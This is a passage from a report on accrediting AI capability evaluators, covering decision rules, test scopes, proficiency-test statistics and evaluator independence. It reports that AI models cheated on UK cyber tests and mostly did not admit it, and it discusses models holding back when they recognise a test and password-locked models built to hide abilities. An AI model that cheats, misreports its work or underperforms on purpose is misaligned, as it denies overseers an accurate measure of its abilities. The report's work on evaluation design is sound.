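When a laboratory states that an item meets a requirement, it also needs a *decision rule* for how uncertainty counts near the limit. The German metals institute fem describes this as a condition of any conformity statement in fem's *Flexibly accredited testing laboratory according to DIN EN ISO/IEC 17025:2018*. The rule can settle disputes like the earlier one between bodies A and B, which scored model X at 52 and 48 against a threshold of 50. Their reproducibility standard deviation was 3.6 points.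 Suppose the rule presumes that a model is dangerous unless its score is low enough to rule that out with 95 percent confidence:

**highest score that clears a model = 50 − 1.645 × 3.6 ≈ 44.1**

A and B would now reach the same conclusion, since neither score is low enough to clear the model. If the rule instead required proof that a model was above the threshold, the score would have to reach 55.9, and they would agree again. But the rule only moves the point where laboratories are likely to disagree. Under the stricter rule, two laboratories would often disagree about a model whose true average was around 44.

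The choice between these rules determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk of an error. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory apply a rule set by regulation, so a legislature could make that choice.

### A scope for one cyber test

Accreditation bodies write scopes as tables of tests and methods. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for a Spanish laboratory, for example, pairs each electromagnetic test on car parts with a numbered standard. Software tests have scopes too. One from Standards Malaysia (2026) has columns for the product, the properties measured and the method. An entry for Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks used in the institutes' joint exercises, might look like this:

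| Item tested | Property measured | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Language model of a recorded version, run as an agent | Average success rate on the 40 Cybench tasks, from 0 to 100 percent | Laboratory procedure, version 1: named release of one harness; command line and Python; no internet access; ten attempts per task; 2.5 million tokens per attempt; temperature 0.7; success if the agent returns the correct flag without cheating |

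The number of attempts, token limit and temperature come from the institutes' July 2025 baseline. An assessor could watch the laboratory run the procedure, check that the harness matches the recorded release and ask to see how reviewers identify cheating.

A report under this scope would not show how the model performs with a larger budget, which is a serious limitation because AISI's estimates of cyber time horizons rise steeply with the token cap. The report also wouldn't cover the developer's own harness, tasks outside Cybench, or the model's next version. Similarly, Kalkar and colleagues say an IVO's findings should not transfer automatically to an updated model or a different setting.

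The laboratory could still run the same model with 50 million tokens and publish the result, but not as an accredited result. The scope also would not cover a statement that the model can't carry out a real cyberattack. Cybench's tasks have no defenders watching the network, and they come from public competitions whose solutions a newer model may have seen in training.

### Laboratories already accredited for AI tests

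At least one laboratory has an AI test in its scope of accreditation. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that the South Korean institute added ISO/IEC TS 4213 in November 2024. Korea's accreditation body, KOLAS, accredits laboratories under the Korean version of ISO/IEC 17025 and runs its schemes under ISO/IEC 17011, according to its *Testing Laboratories*. The institute's AI test is therefore accredited by a body that itself follows the international standard for accreditation bodies.

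The test is much simpler than an evaluation of an AI agent. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers machine-learning classifiers, which sort items into categories, such as scans with and without a tumor. The laboratory runs the classifier on items with known labels and counts how often it is right. The labels are the true values that capability tests lack, and laboratories can't disagree over tools, budget or internet access because a classifier has none. The Busan scope shows that AI software can fit within ISO/IEC 17025, but it gives little guidance on the requirements that agent evaluators would find hardest to meet.

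An industrial certification forum later designated the same institute to test the quality of AI systems as well, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Designated*. The designation did not extend the institute's KOLAS scope. CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* reports that the Chinese laboratory CTTL issued a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to a car website's language model. A laboratory can issue certificates for tests outside its accredited scope, so this alone does not show that an accreditation body had assessed the test. In Poland, an institute for AI and cybersecurity has an ISO/IEC 17025 certificate, but Łukasiewicz's *Certyfikat akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) leaves the list of accredited tests to a separate document, and a customer cannot tell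 from the institute's name whether that list includes an AI test.

More laboratories could apply for accreditation if they had published methods to cite. China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued *GB/T 45288.2-2025*, a national standard on metrics and methods for testing large models, in February 2025. According to ETRI, ISO and IEC have published TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing whose development Korean researchers led. It is too general to specify which harness laboratories should use.

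### Whether an accredited test measures danger

The main objection to accrediting AI evaluators is that a laboratory can perform a method perfectly even when the method reveals little about how dangerous a model is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that AI benchmarks and audits often generalize poorly to real use and often have weak *construct validity*, meaning that they don't accurately measure the abstract concept they are supposed to, such as deception. Accreditation could make matters worse if judges or ministers took an official mark on a Cybench report as proof that a model was safe.

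Supporters of accreditation can fairly answer the charge that it claims too much by pointing to its narrow scope. A water laboratory is accredited to measure lead, and a health authority decides how much lead is dangerous. An AI laboratory could likewise report a success rate and leave a regulator to decide what it means. But the health authority can draw on decades of medical evidence about lead, and an AI regulator has nothing comparable to connect a Cybench score with attacks on real companies.

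The evidence a laboratory needs to validate its method depends on the method's intended use. A laboratory could probably now validate a method for measuring success on 40 tasks under fixed conditions. To validate one for identifying models that could carry out serious attacks, it would need evidence linking scores to such attacks, and an assessor should refuse to include that use in the laboratory's scope of accreditation without it. A regulator that wants to base a duty on accredited results would have to ask for the second kind of validation or supply the missing evidence itself.

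Scopes can also change as methods improve. Accreditation periods are long by AI standards. The Malaysian software scope runs for five years, and the Spanish laboratory's lasts until June 2028. If a scope fixed one harness for that long, the evaluator would soon be measuring outdated performance. Some laboratories have *flexible scopes*, which let them update their methods. One of them, fem, is accredited for about 200 procedures and may use different editions of standardized or equivalent methods.

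An AI laboratory with similar freedom could update its harness without waiting for a new assessment, provided that it validated each change and recorded which version produced which score. It would still need an agreed standard method to start from, and frequent changes would make its results harder to compare with those of other laboratories. A workable compromise would be to keep one procedure fixed for comparison and update a second to use the best available elicitation.

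## How an interlaboratory comparison of AI evaluators would work

In an *interlaboratory comparison*, two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions fixed beforehand to find out whether they get the same result. An assessor can't learn this by reading one laboratory's records or watching it run a test. Laboratories that test food, water or blood make these comparisons routinely. AI evaluators could too, and in one respect more easily, because they can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas samples of something like river water always differ slightly.

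### Studying a method or judging a laboratory

A comparison under Part 2 of ISO 5725 studies a method, by having several laboratories repeat it on identical items. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the calculation, where *n* is the number of runs at each laboratory:

**reproducibility variance = variance of the laboratories' averages + (1 − 1/n) × repeatability variance**

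The variance of an average of *n* runs includes only 1/*n* of the repeatability variance, so the last term adds the rest. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 2 points between runs and 3 points between laboratories. If each laboratory makes five runs, the averages have an expected variance of 9 + 4/5 = 9.8. Adding four-fifths of 4, or 3.2, gives 13, the same figure as before.

A *proficiency test* instead measures the laboratories' performance against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC 17043 (*Conformity assessment*, 2023) sets requirements for the organizations that run these tests, and a companion standard, ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), gives the statistical methods. Accreditation bodies such as Cofrac accredit the organizers as well as the laboratories.

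Any protocol for AI would have to define "reproducibility", because researchers use the word differently. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses it for agreement between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question. On 13 of 15 questions, GPT-5's answers agreed better across rewordings than across repeats of an identical prompt. That could not be true of a method under ISO's definition, where reproducibility variance includes repeatability variance and so can't be smaller. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) notes that factory engineers apply the term only to the between-laboratory part of the variance, which is 9 rather than 13 in the example above.

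A method study needs laboratories of known competence and a proficiency test needs a valid method, but AI evaluators have established neither. For new fields, ISO/IEC suggests a pilot that follows the full plan of a proficiency test without judging the participants. AI evaluators could start with such a pilot, then run a method study, and judge laboratories only once they know how much the results of competent laboratories differ. For tests simpler than agent evaluations, the method study could examine a procedure from the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the national standard with metrics for how well large models understand and generate content.

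### A proficiency round, step by step

The organizer, or provider, first chooses an item for participants to test. ISO/IEC allows the item to be a data set, an image or other information, so a file of model weights qualifies. The provider must show that every participant gets essentially the same item and that it won't change noticeably during the round. For weights, the provider can show both with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file.

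Next the provider writes a plan covering what participants will do and report, the likely sources of error, the statistical analysis, the criteria for judging performance and the response to suspected collusion. Providers may take advice but may not contract out the planning, the judging or the approval of the report. They tell participants to treat the item like a routine sample, because a laboratory that used its best engineers and tripled the token budget might score very well, but that score would be a poor measure of its ordinary work.

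In the strictest kind of blind test, the laboratory can't tell the test item from a customer's sample. ISO/IEC acknowledges that this is hard to organize, and it would be even harder with a well-known open-weight model, because an evaluator would soon recognize it. A weaker form of blinding is easy to organize. Each participant submits its results before seeing the others' results or the value the provider treats as correct. Under that rule, Singapore could still have repaired its parser after the 2024 pilot, but the provider would have scored the original 89.9 and kept both the original and corrected figures on file.

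The value treated as correct is the *assigned value*. ISO/IEC lists five common ways to set one, and AI evaluators could use some of them:

| Source of the assigned value | Example from another field | Could AI evaluators use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The provider adds a known amount of lead to clean water | Yes for marking, with transcripts that contain planted cheating |
| Certified reference material | A solution with a certified concentration | No, since nobody certifies a model's capability |
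| One laboratory's result | A reference laboratory measures a resistor | Not yet, since no evaluator has that standing |
| Consensus of expert laboratories | Specialists agree on a diagnosis from a tissue slide | Yes, if they follow one fixed procedure |
| Consensus of the participants | Most participants identify the same organism | Yes, at the risk that they share an error |

When the results are in, the provider usually turns each one into a z score:

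**z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test**

The standard deviation here is the spread expected among competent laboratories. Experts or a regulator can set it, or the provider can take it from earlier rounds, a method study or the round's own results. By convention, a z score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

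The assigned value is uncertain too. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories, advises a modified score, z′, when the standard uncertainty of the assigned value is more than 0.3 times the standard deviation set for the test:

**z′ = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / √(standard deviation² + standard uncertainty of assigned value²)**

Another measure, E_n, compares the result with the uncertainty that the laboratory itself claims:

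**E_n = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / √(U_lab² + U_assigned²)**

Each *U* is an *expanded uncertainty*, typically twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range with about 95 percent confidence. An E_n above 1 or below −1 indicates disagreement. A laboratory could pass almost any round on E_n by claiming an uncertainty of 30 points, so a provider should also publish z scores.

A bad score is a reason to investigate. ISO models a single result as the true value plus one error, so it takes several items or rounds to tell whether a laboratory is consistently off or just had a poor run. The provider excludes gross errors such as swapped digits. For other outliers, it can use robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme results without deleting them, since deleting them all would make the laboratories look more consistent than they are.

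### Scoring the 2024 pilot

The 2024 pilot was not a proficiency test, because the three institutes set no pass criteria beforehand. Scoring their results as if it had been one shows how much a pass or fail depends on the measure used.

On GSM8K before debugging, the three institutes' scores had a mean of 93.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4. Singapore's 89.9 would therefore have had a z score of −1.1, well within the acceptable range, and a provider would have passed it even though it contained a known software fault.

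The fault could not have produced a failing score. When the average and standard deviation both come from the participants' own results, an outlier pulls the average toward itself and inflates the standard deviation, so with *p* participants no z score can exceed (*p* − 1)/√*p*. This limit is 1.15 with three participants. It passes 2 only with at least six participants and 3 only with at least eleven, and the institutes' network, NAAIMES, has ten members. Robust statistics loosen the limit, and a standard deviation fixed in advance removes it. If the network had decided beforehand that competent institutes should agree to within a standard deviation of 1 point, Singapore's z score would have been −3.8.

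The American and British institutes published uncertainties for their scores, so E_n can compare them directly. On SQuAD, the reading test, they got 82.7 ± 0.3 and 73.3 ± 0.4:

**E_n = (82.7 − 73.3) / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 9.4 / 0.5 ≈ 19**

This calculation treats the published errors as expanded uncertainties. If they are standard errors, both have to be doubled, which lowers E_n to about 9. The two results disagree either way, which is unsurprising because the institutes deliberately chose different prompts.

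The GSM8K scores are much closer. After debugging, the American score was 96.4 ± 0.5 and the British score 94.8 ± 0.6. E_n is about 2.0 if those errors are expanded uncertainties and about 1.0 if they are standard errors, so the verdict depends on what "±" means here. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) doesn't define it. ISO/IEC requires a provider to have participants state the multiplier and confidence level behind any expanded uncertainty, and that information would have settled the question.

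The published uncertainties appear to be standard errors. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error is 0.51 points for a model that answers 96.4 percent correctly and 0.61 points for one that answers 94.8 percent correctly. Both values round to the published figures. Even if they are standard errors, the rounded scores don't settle whether the two results agree, because they are compatible with a gap of 20, 21 or 22 questions, which puts E_n anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05.

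E_n also assumes that the two errors are independent. Here they are not, because both institutes asked the same questions, and a lucky or unlucky choice of questions would have moved both scores together. Comparing the results question by question would be more sensitive. If the outcomes differed on just 21 questions, all in the American institute's favor, chance would be a very poor explanation. If they differed on 201, split 111 to 90 in its favor, chance would be quite plausible. The total scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish item-level results.

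E_n shows only whether the two institutes' scores are compatible given their claimed uncertainties, not which institute was wrong. ISO/IEC reserves judgments based on claimed uncertainty for tests whose assigned value is traceable to a recognized reference, and neither institute's score is traceable to one.

### What metrology institutes have done about AI

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards and regularly compare them with one another. Their interest in AI is growing. A session on AI was among the most popular at an October 2024 workshop for the institutes' directors, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2024). Agnès Delaborde of the French institute LNE spoke there about using metrology to control generative AI.

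In *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes, invited proposals for a project of up to three years on the uncertainty of AI outputs, with benchmark procedures that use standardized data. Its examples are mainly medical and industrial. EURAMET says a lack of generally accepted metrics is holding back technical standards for AI testing. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's metrology institute, NPL, offers standard data sets and evaluation techniques. However, it regards ongoing conformity assessment of AI algorithms as probably outside such institutes' remit, and notes that they lack the money and staff of large technology companies.

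Neither EURAMET nor NPL describes a completed comparison of AI evaluators. The nearest published equivalents are probably the government institutes' joint exercises. These resemble the pilots that ISO/IEC recommends for new fields, in which participants' results are not judged.

### A round for AI agents

A first round could give about ten laboratories two frozen open-weight models and a shared set of 40 private hacking tasks. Each model would be a *reference item*, a stable, well-characterized object that laboratories test to check their methods. Two models of similar but unequal ability are better than one, because the organizers can estimate each laboratory's precision without having it repeat the same test. Chemists use a similar "split-level" design.

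Batzner and colleagues found that the same weights can give different results when run through different serving software. The provider should therefore supply the serving software with the frozen weights and specify the numerical precision at which to run the model.

In the *common arm* of the round, every laboratory would use the same harness, tools, token cap and marking rules, and make ten attempts at each task. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt, with each attempt capped at 50 million tokens. At that price, 800 attempts would cost a laboratory about $8,000, plus staff time.

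The number of attempts limits how strict the provider can be. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, the average of 400 independent attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The figure is lower if the tasks vary in difficulty. If the provider set the standard deviation for the test at 1 point, laboratories could fail through bad luck, so 3 points would be more reasonable.

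Judge models can add further variation. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items even at a temperature of zero. It also discusses a benchmark in which the measured difference between two setups varied by a median of 14.4 points across identical reruns. The provider should measure how repeatable the marking is before setting pass criteria.

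The rules must also define which successes count. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a set of AISI cyber tests cheated and that most didn't admit it when asked. Reviewers therefore have to read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on its own account.

Every laboratory would hand over its full transcripts. The shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed can already store an agent's tool calls and the logs of its test environment. It also keeps accepted records unchanged and enters corrections separately. With the transcripts in hand, the provider can mark all the runs again by a single procedure and separate faults in running the test from faults in marking it. The made-up results below assume an assigned value of 50 and a standard deviation of 3:

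| Laboratory | Its own score | z | Score after the provider re-marks the transcripts | Score with free elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 51 | 0.3 | 51 | 58 |
| Q | 47 | −1.0 | 48 | 71 |
| R | 62 | 4.0 | 50 | 66 |
| S | 41 | −3.0 | 41 | 52 |

Laboratory R ran the test normally but marked it far too generously. Re-marking doesn't correct laboratory S's result, so its engineers should look for a fault in their installation, perhaps a failed network connection or an incorrect token limit.

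The last column comes from a *free arm*, in which each laboratory builds the best harness it can within a stated budget. The provider marks these runs too. A z score would be misleading here because it would penalize laboratory Q for finding more capability than the others. It is better to measure how far each laboratory falls short of the best confirmed result. The provider should rerun the winning harness before using its score as the benchmark, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If eight laboratories had equally good harnesses and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the top score would be about 3.6 points too high on average. A proficiency test with only a common arm would not show that laboratory Q, whose common score is slightly below average, is the best of the four at drawing out what the model can do.

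A cheaper exercise would test only the reviewers. The provider would send every reviewer the same transcripts, some with planted cheating, and compare their verdicts. Medical laboratories do much the same with stained blood films. If the provider doesn't know the right verdict, it can set one by consensus and drop any transcript on which too few reviewers agree. ISO/IEC gives 80 percent agreement as an example cutoff. With two reviewers, that means dropping every transcript on which they differ. Im's two annotators differed on about a quarter of their conversations, so a provider could lose many of its hardest and most useful cases.

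### Difficulties with the design

The lack of a true value is a less serious problem in the common arm than it looks, because the laboratories measure the model's long-run average under one fixed procedure. Competent laboratories can estimate that average by consensus, as they do with metal hardness. Other fields also assign values by expert judgment when no instrument can supply them, as with the intensity of a taste.

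**Shared under-elicitation.** Z scores based on the laboratories' average would not reveal an error that all the laboratories share. If ten laboratories all got 30 percent from a model that could reach 60 percent, they would all have good z scores. Chemists catch such errors by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much of it the laboratories find. The provider of an AI comparison could try something similar by training a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The laboratories would then try to match, without the password, the score the model gets with it. This would measure their skill at recovering a deliberately hidden ability, which may be easier or harder than finding one that nobody has noticed. The provider could also keep the ordinary reference model and test it again two years later with better harnesses. Any gain would show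 how much the laboratories had missed, though too late to correct their original reports.

A small group of participants limits how large a z score can be and makes a consensus value less reliable. If the assigned value is a plain average and the laboratories' spread matches the standard deviation set for the test, at least 12 participants are needed to bring the average's uncertainty within Eurachem's limit of 0.3 times that standard deviation. NAAIMES, with ten members, would fall just short. Other fields handle small groups with methods such as the z′ score, criteria fixed in advance and direct comparisons between two laboratories. In these comparisons, the laboratory with better equipment or a stronger record often acts as the reference for the other, which AI evaluators can't yet do. Looking at results from several rounds also helps, but ISO/IEC discourages averaging the scores because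 a good average can hide one bad failure.

Small numbers also make anonymity difficult. Providers keep participants' identities confidential unless the participants agree otherwise, but in a group of ten an insider could probably guess who did badly. A regulator choosing a laboratory would want the names, so participants in an AI scheme should agree to disclosure in advance. If the item being tested is a developer's closed model, the developer must consent too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.

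**Leaked tasks.** Laboratories can tune their harnesses to tasks they have already seen, and developers of later models can also learn from a leak. A frozen model can't learn from a leak that happens after its training. To replace leaked tasks, the provider has to write new ones and show that they are as hard as the old ones, whereas a chemist can prepare another batch of samples. The provider could repeat a few secret tasks in each round to link the scores. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods while keeping sensitive data sets private, partly to avoid contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models. A provider might use similar environments so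 that laboratories can run tasks but not copy them.

**Hosted models that change.** The most capable models are mostly closed, so their developers can alter them during a round. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a reliability failure in a preregistered study of language models on shared servers. Other fields deal with unstable items by checking them during the round and adding the instability to the uncertainty. The provider of an AI round could run a small fixed test on the hosted model every day. If the results drifted with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard deviation set for the comparison was 3, the combined figure would be √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. A laboratory 10 points from the assigned value would then score 2.8 instead of 3.3 and get a warning instead of a demand for corrective action. This adjustment is fair to the laboratory, but it makes real faults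 harder to catch. If the model changed suddenly halfway through, the provider might have to discard the round.

An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which a water sample being measured for lead cannot do. Measurement by consensus has no ready way to handle this. If the model recognizes every laboratory's test and holds back, the laboratories will agree on a score that is too low. If it recognizes only the less realistic tests, their scores will differ for a reason that has little to do with how competently they run or mark tests. The provider of the comparison could count how often the model mentions at each laboratory that it might be in a test and compare those rates with the scores, though this would miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Using an older reference model that rarely shows suspicion makes it easier to judge the laboratories fairly, but a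 laboratory that passes on such a model has not shown that it can test a newer one that recognizes tests.

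## Accreditation schemes for AI testers, and how testers are kept independent

Two organizations began accrediting AI testers in 2026, one in Singapore and one in the cybersecurity industry. Neither lists an interlaboratory comparison among its requirements, and both cover firms that test businesses' AI applications rather than frontier models. Accreditation for frontier evaluators has only been proposed so far. The proposals focus more on independence than on measurement. An evaluator can lose its independence depending on who pays it, chooses it and gives it access to the model.

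### What the schemes assess

Singapore's scheme grew out of a government-backed sandbox that had tested 30 AI applications in 14 sectors since February 2025 (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026). According to Singapore's economic development agency, EDB (2026), businesses wanted outside testers but struggled to identify capable ones because nobody had defined what made an AI testing firm qualified. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the regulator IMDA, announced the scheme in May and named the first five accredited firms on October 14. They are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

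According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm states which testing services it offers, and the foundation checks those claims against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, though that commitment has no bearing on how well the firm tests. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, compared with five years for the Malaysian software scope. The shorter term suits a field where methods quickly become outdated.

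As under ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation covers only a documented scope. IMDA's chief executive stressed at the launch that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). IMDA published a separate kit for testing agents on the same day, so the first accreditations may well be based on the older guidance for chatbots and similar applications. The foundation also introduces accredited firms to potential customers. It charges no fees, which removes one reason to pass weak applicants, but it is still trying to grow the market it oversees.

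CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched its Security Testing of AI standard in August 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The standard covers firms that test systems built on generative AI. CREST assesses their expertise, methods, quality controls and tools, and whether their evidence supports their conclusions (Compare the Cloud, *Testing the testers*). Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for it at the same time. The tests cover every part of a system that an attacker might use, including the model's data sources, memory and plugins. A firm could be excellent at this kind of testing but have no experience measuring what a frontier model can do with 50 million tokens.

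Buyers could easily confuse this standard with another that CREST introduced in July, which covers firms that use AI in their own penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms with that accreditation, which doesn't show that any of them can test an AI system.

The British government has set out options rather than a scheme. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) summarizes them:

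- **Certify or register individual professionals.** Clients could check an assessor's credentials, but the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body.
- **Certify particular processes, such as performance testing.** This would standardize some work quickly, but the cost could shut out small firms, and fixed standards could soon be out of date.
- **Accredit whole organizations through UKAS.** An accredited firm would have a recognized mark of competence and impartiality, but there are still few technical standards to accredit it against.

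In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the British computing society, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The roadmap had planned such a group to identify the skills AI assessors need. A new government has since replaced the one that wrote the roadmap, and it may choose differently. The project that UKAS describes as its contribution concerns management certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, not laboratories that measure models.

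Korea's accreditation body, KOLAS, accredited the Busan laboratory for a test of AI classifiers. Because the laboratory works under ISO/IEC 17025, it has a general duty to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. The certificate that the Chinese laboratory CTTL issued is for a product, not a tester.

The closest thing to an accreditation scheme for frontier evaluators is a proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It includes a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. Organizations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and their quality management.

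| Scheme | Who accredits | Whom it covers | Validity and cost | Must applicants' results agree with other testers'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme (open) | AI Verify Foundation | Testers of generative AI applications | 12 months, no fees | Not among the published criteria |
| Security Testing of AI (open) | CREST | Security testers of generative AI systems | Not stated in coverage of the launch | Not among the reported criteria |
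| UK roadmap's accreditation option | UKAS | AI assurance firms in general | Not set | Not set |
| Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program (proposed) | Not settled | Auditors of frontier developers | Not set | Not for entry, but agreement would be a measure of audit quality |

The last entry is the most relevant to whether two testers would reach the same finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Both checks would show how often auditors disagree, though neither would require them to agree before they start work.

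### Who pays

Frontier evaluators currently get most of their funding from philanthropy and from developers. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result, which addresses the most direct conflict of interest. But an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors before the 2008 crisis as a warning that such expectations can lead auditors to approve clients without real scrutiny.

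Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. That would be hard to apply here because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned all its income from these developers, in equal shares, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. An evaluator could also take other work, but it would have to avoid selling advice to the companies it assesses.

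The paper lists several other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or the whole industry through a levy. Insurers have reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and the paper doesn't recommend one. Several of its contributors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would gain business from compulsory audits.

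Evaluators' staff can also have conflicts of interest, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and would require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also favor cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. But the field probably has only a few hundred full-time staff, so long periods could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

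### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, a practice known as *evaluator shopping*. It can benefit from shopping even when every evaluator is competent and honest. In the earlier example, results from different bodies had a reproducibility standard deviation of 3.6 points and a capability counted as dangerous at 50. Suppose a model's general mean across bodies is 52. One body has a 29 percent chance of scoring it below 50. If the developer can commission *k* independent evaluations and submit only the lowest:

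**chance of a score below the threshold = 1 − (1 − 0.29)^k**

With three evaluations the chance is 64 percent, and with five it is 82 percent. For a model with a mean of 60, even five evaluations would produce a score below 50 less than 2 percent of the time, so shopping for a low score helps only when the model's mean is near the threshold. A developer that had learned from past contracts which body tends to give low scores would not need to pay for five evaluations.

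Standard contract terms would help if they required developers to disclose every evaluation they commissioned. Brundage and colleagues report that some developers don't reveal who their evaluators were. With full disclosure, a regulator could at least see that the 48 it received was the lowest of five scores.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic, which would itself be regulated, addressed evaluator shopping in a framework for regulating frontier developers that it published in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish its own review and say whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information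 but could otherwise publish freely, including complaints about how the developer treated it. The approval clause in OpenAI's published contract excerpts gives evaluators considerably less freedom.

The framework is more tentative about how to keep evaluators honest:

- **Licensing.** Governments should explore licensing evaluators, who would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding and shareholdings.
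- **Ratings.** Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigor of their public reasoning.
- **Random assignment.** Agencies could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases.
- **Pooled funding.** Governments could pay evaluators or arrange a common fund, so that none depended on a single developer.

Anthropic says agencies could use ratings and random assignment, but its proposal would only require developers to engage one evaluator. Unless a government adopted random assignment, developers would still choose their own evaluators, which Anthropic warns may lead to evaluator shopping.

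The framework could both hurt and help Anthropic commercially. It would give evaluators more access and freedom than they usually have now, and an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if an evaluator lacked the time or access to test properly. Such rules would cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so it would have to change less than a rival that doesn't if a law were built around them. The proposals apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so they would not obviously help Anthropic by burdening small competitors.

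Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing the lowest of five scores, but evaluators would still disagree. The model with a mean of 52 would have a 29 percent chance of being assigned an evaluator that scored it below 50. An agency could assign two evaluators and clear a model only if both scored it below the threshold, which would cut that chance to about 8 percent. But a model with a mean of 48, which ought to pass, would then fail about half the time.

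Ratings based on public reasoning have a similar weakness. An evaluator can explain a result carefully and still use a harness that scores every model 5 points too low, as Singapore's parser did with Llama in 2024. A proficiency test could catch this error, so an agency that rated evaluators should include their z scores.

Anthropic also suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. Developers would then no longer control evaluators' payment, but the agency would still need a legal basis for access to the models. In September 2026, three months after publishing its framework, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which the law allowed.

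### Who grants access

Even an evaluator with independent funding depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften or withhold findings for fear of losing access to the next model. Pooled funding doesn't remove that fear, and random assignment helps only if the developer must accept the assigned evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement would be taking a considerable risk by doing this.

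Access also includes time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That leaves little time to debug a harness or repeat a surprising result, so short deadlines probably make evaluators disagree more.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to three standards mentioned in the code:

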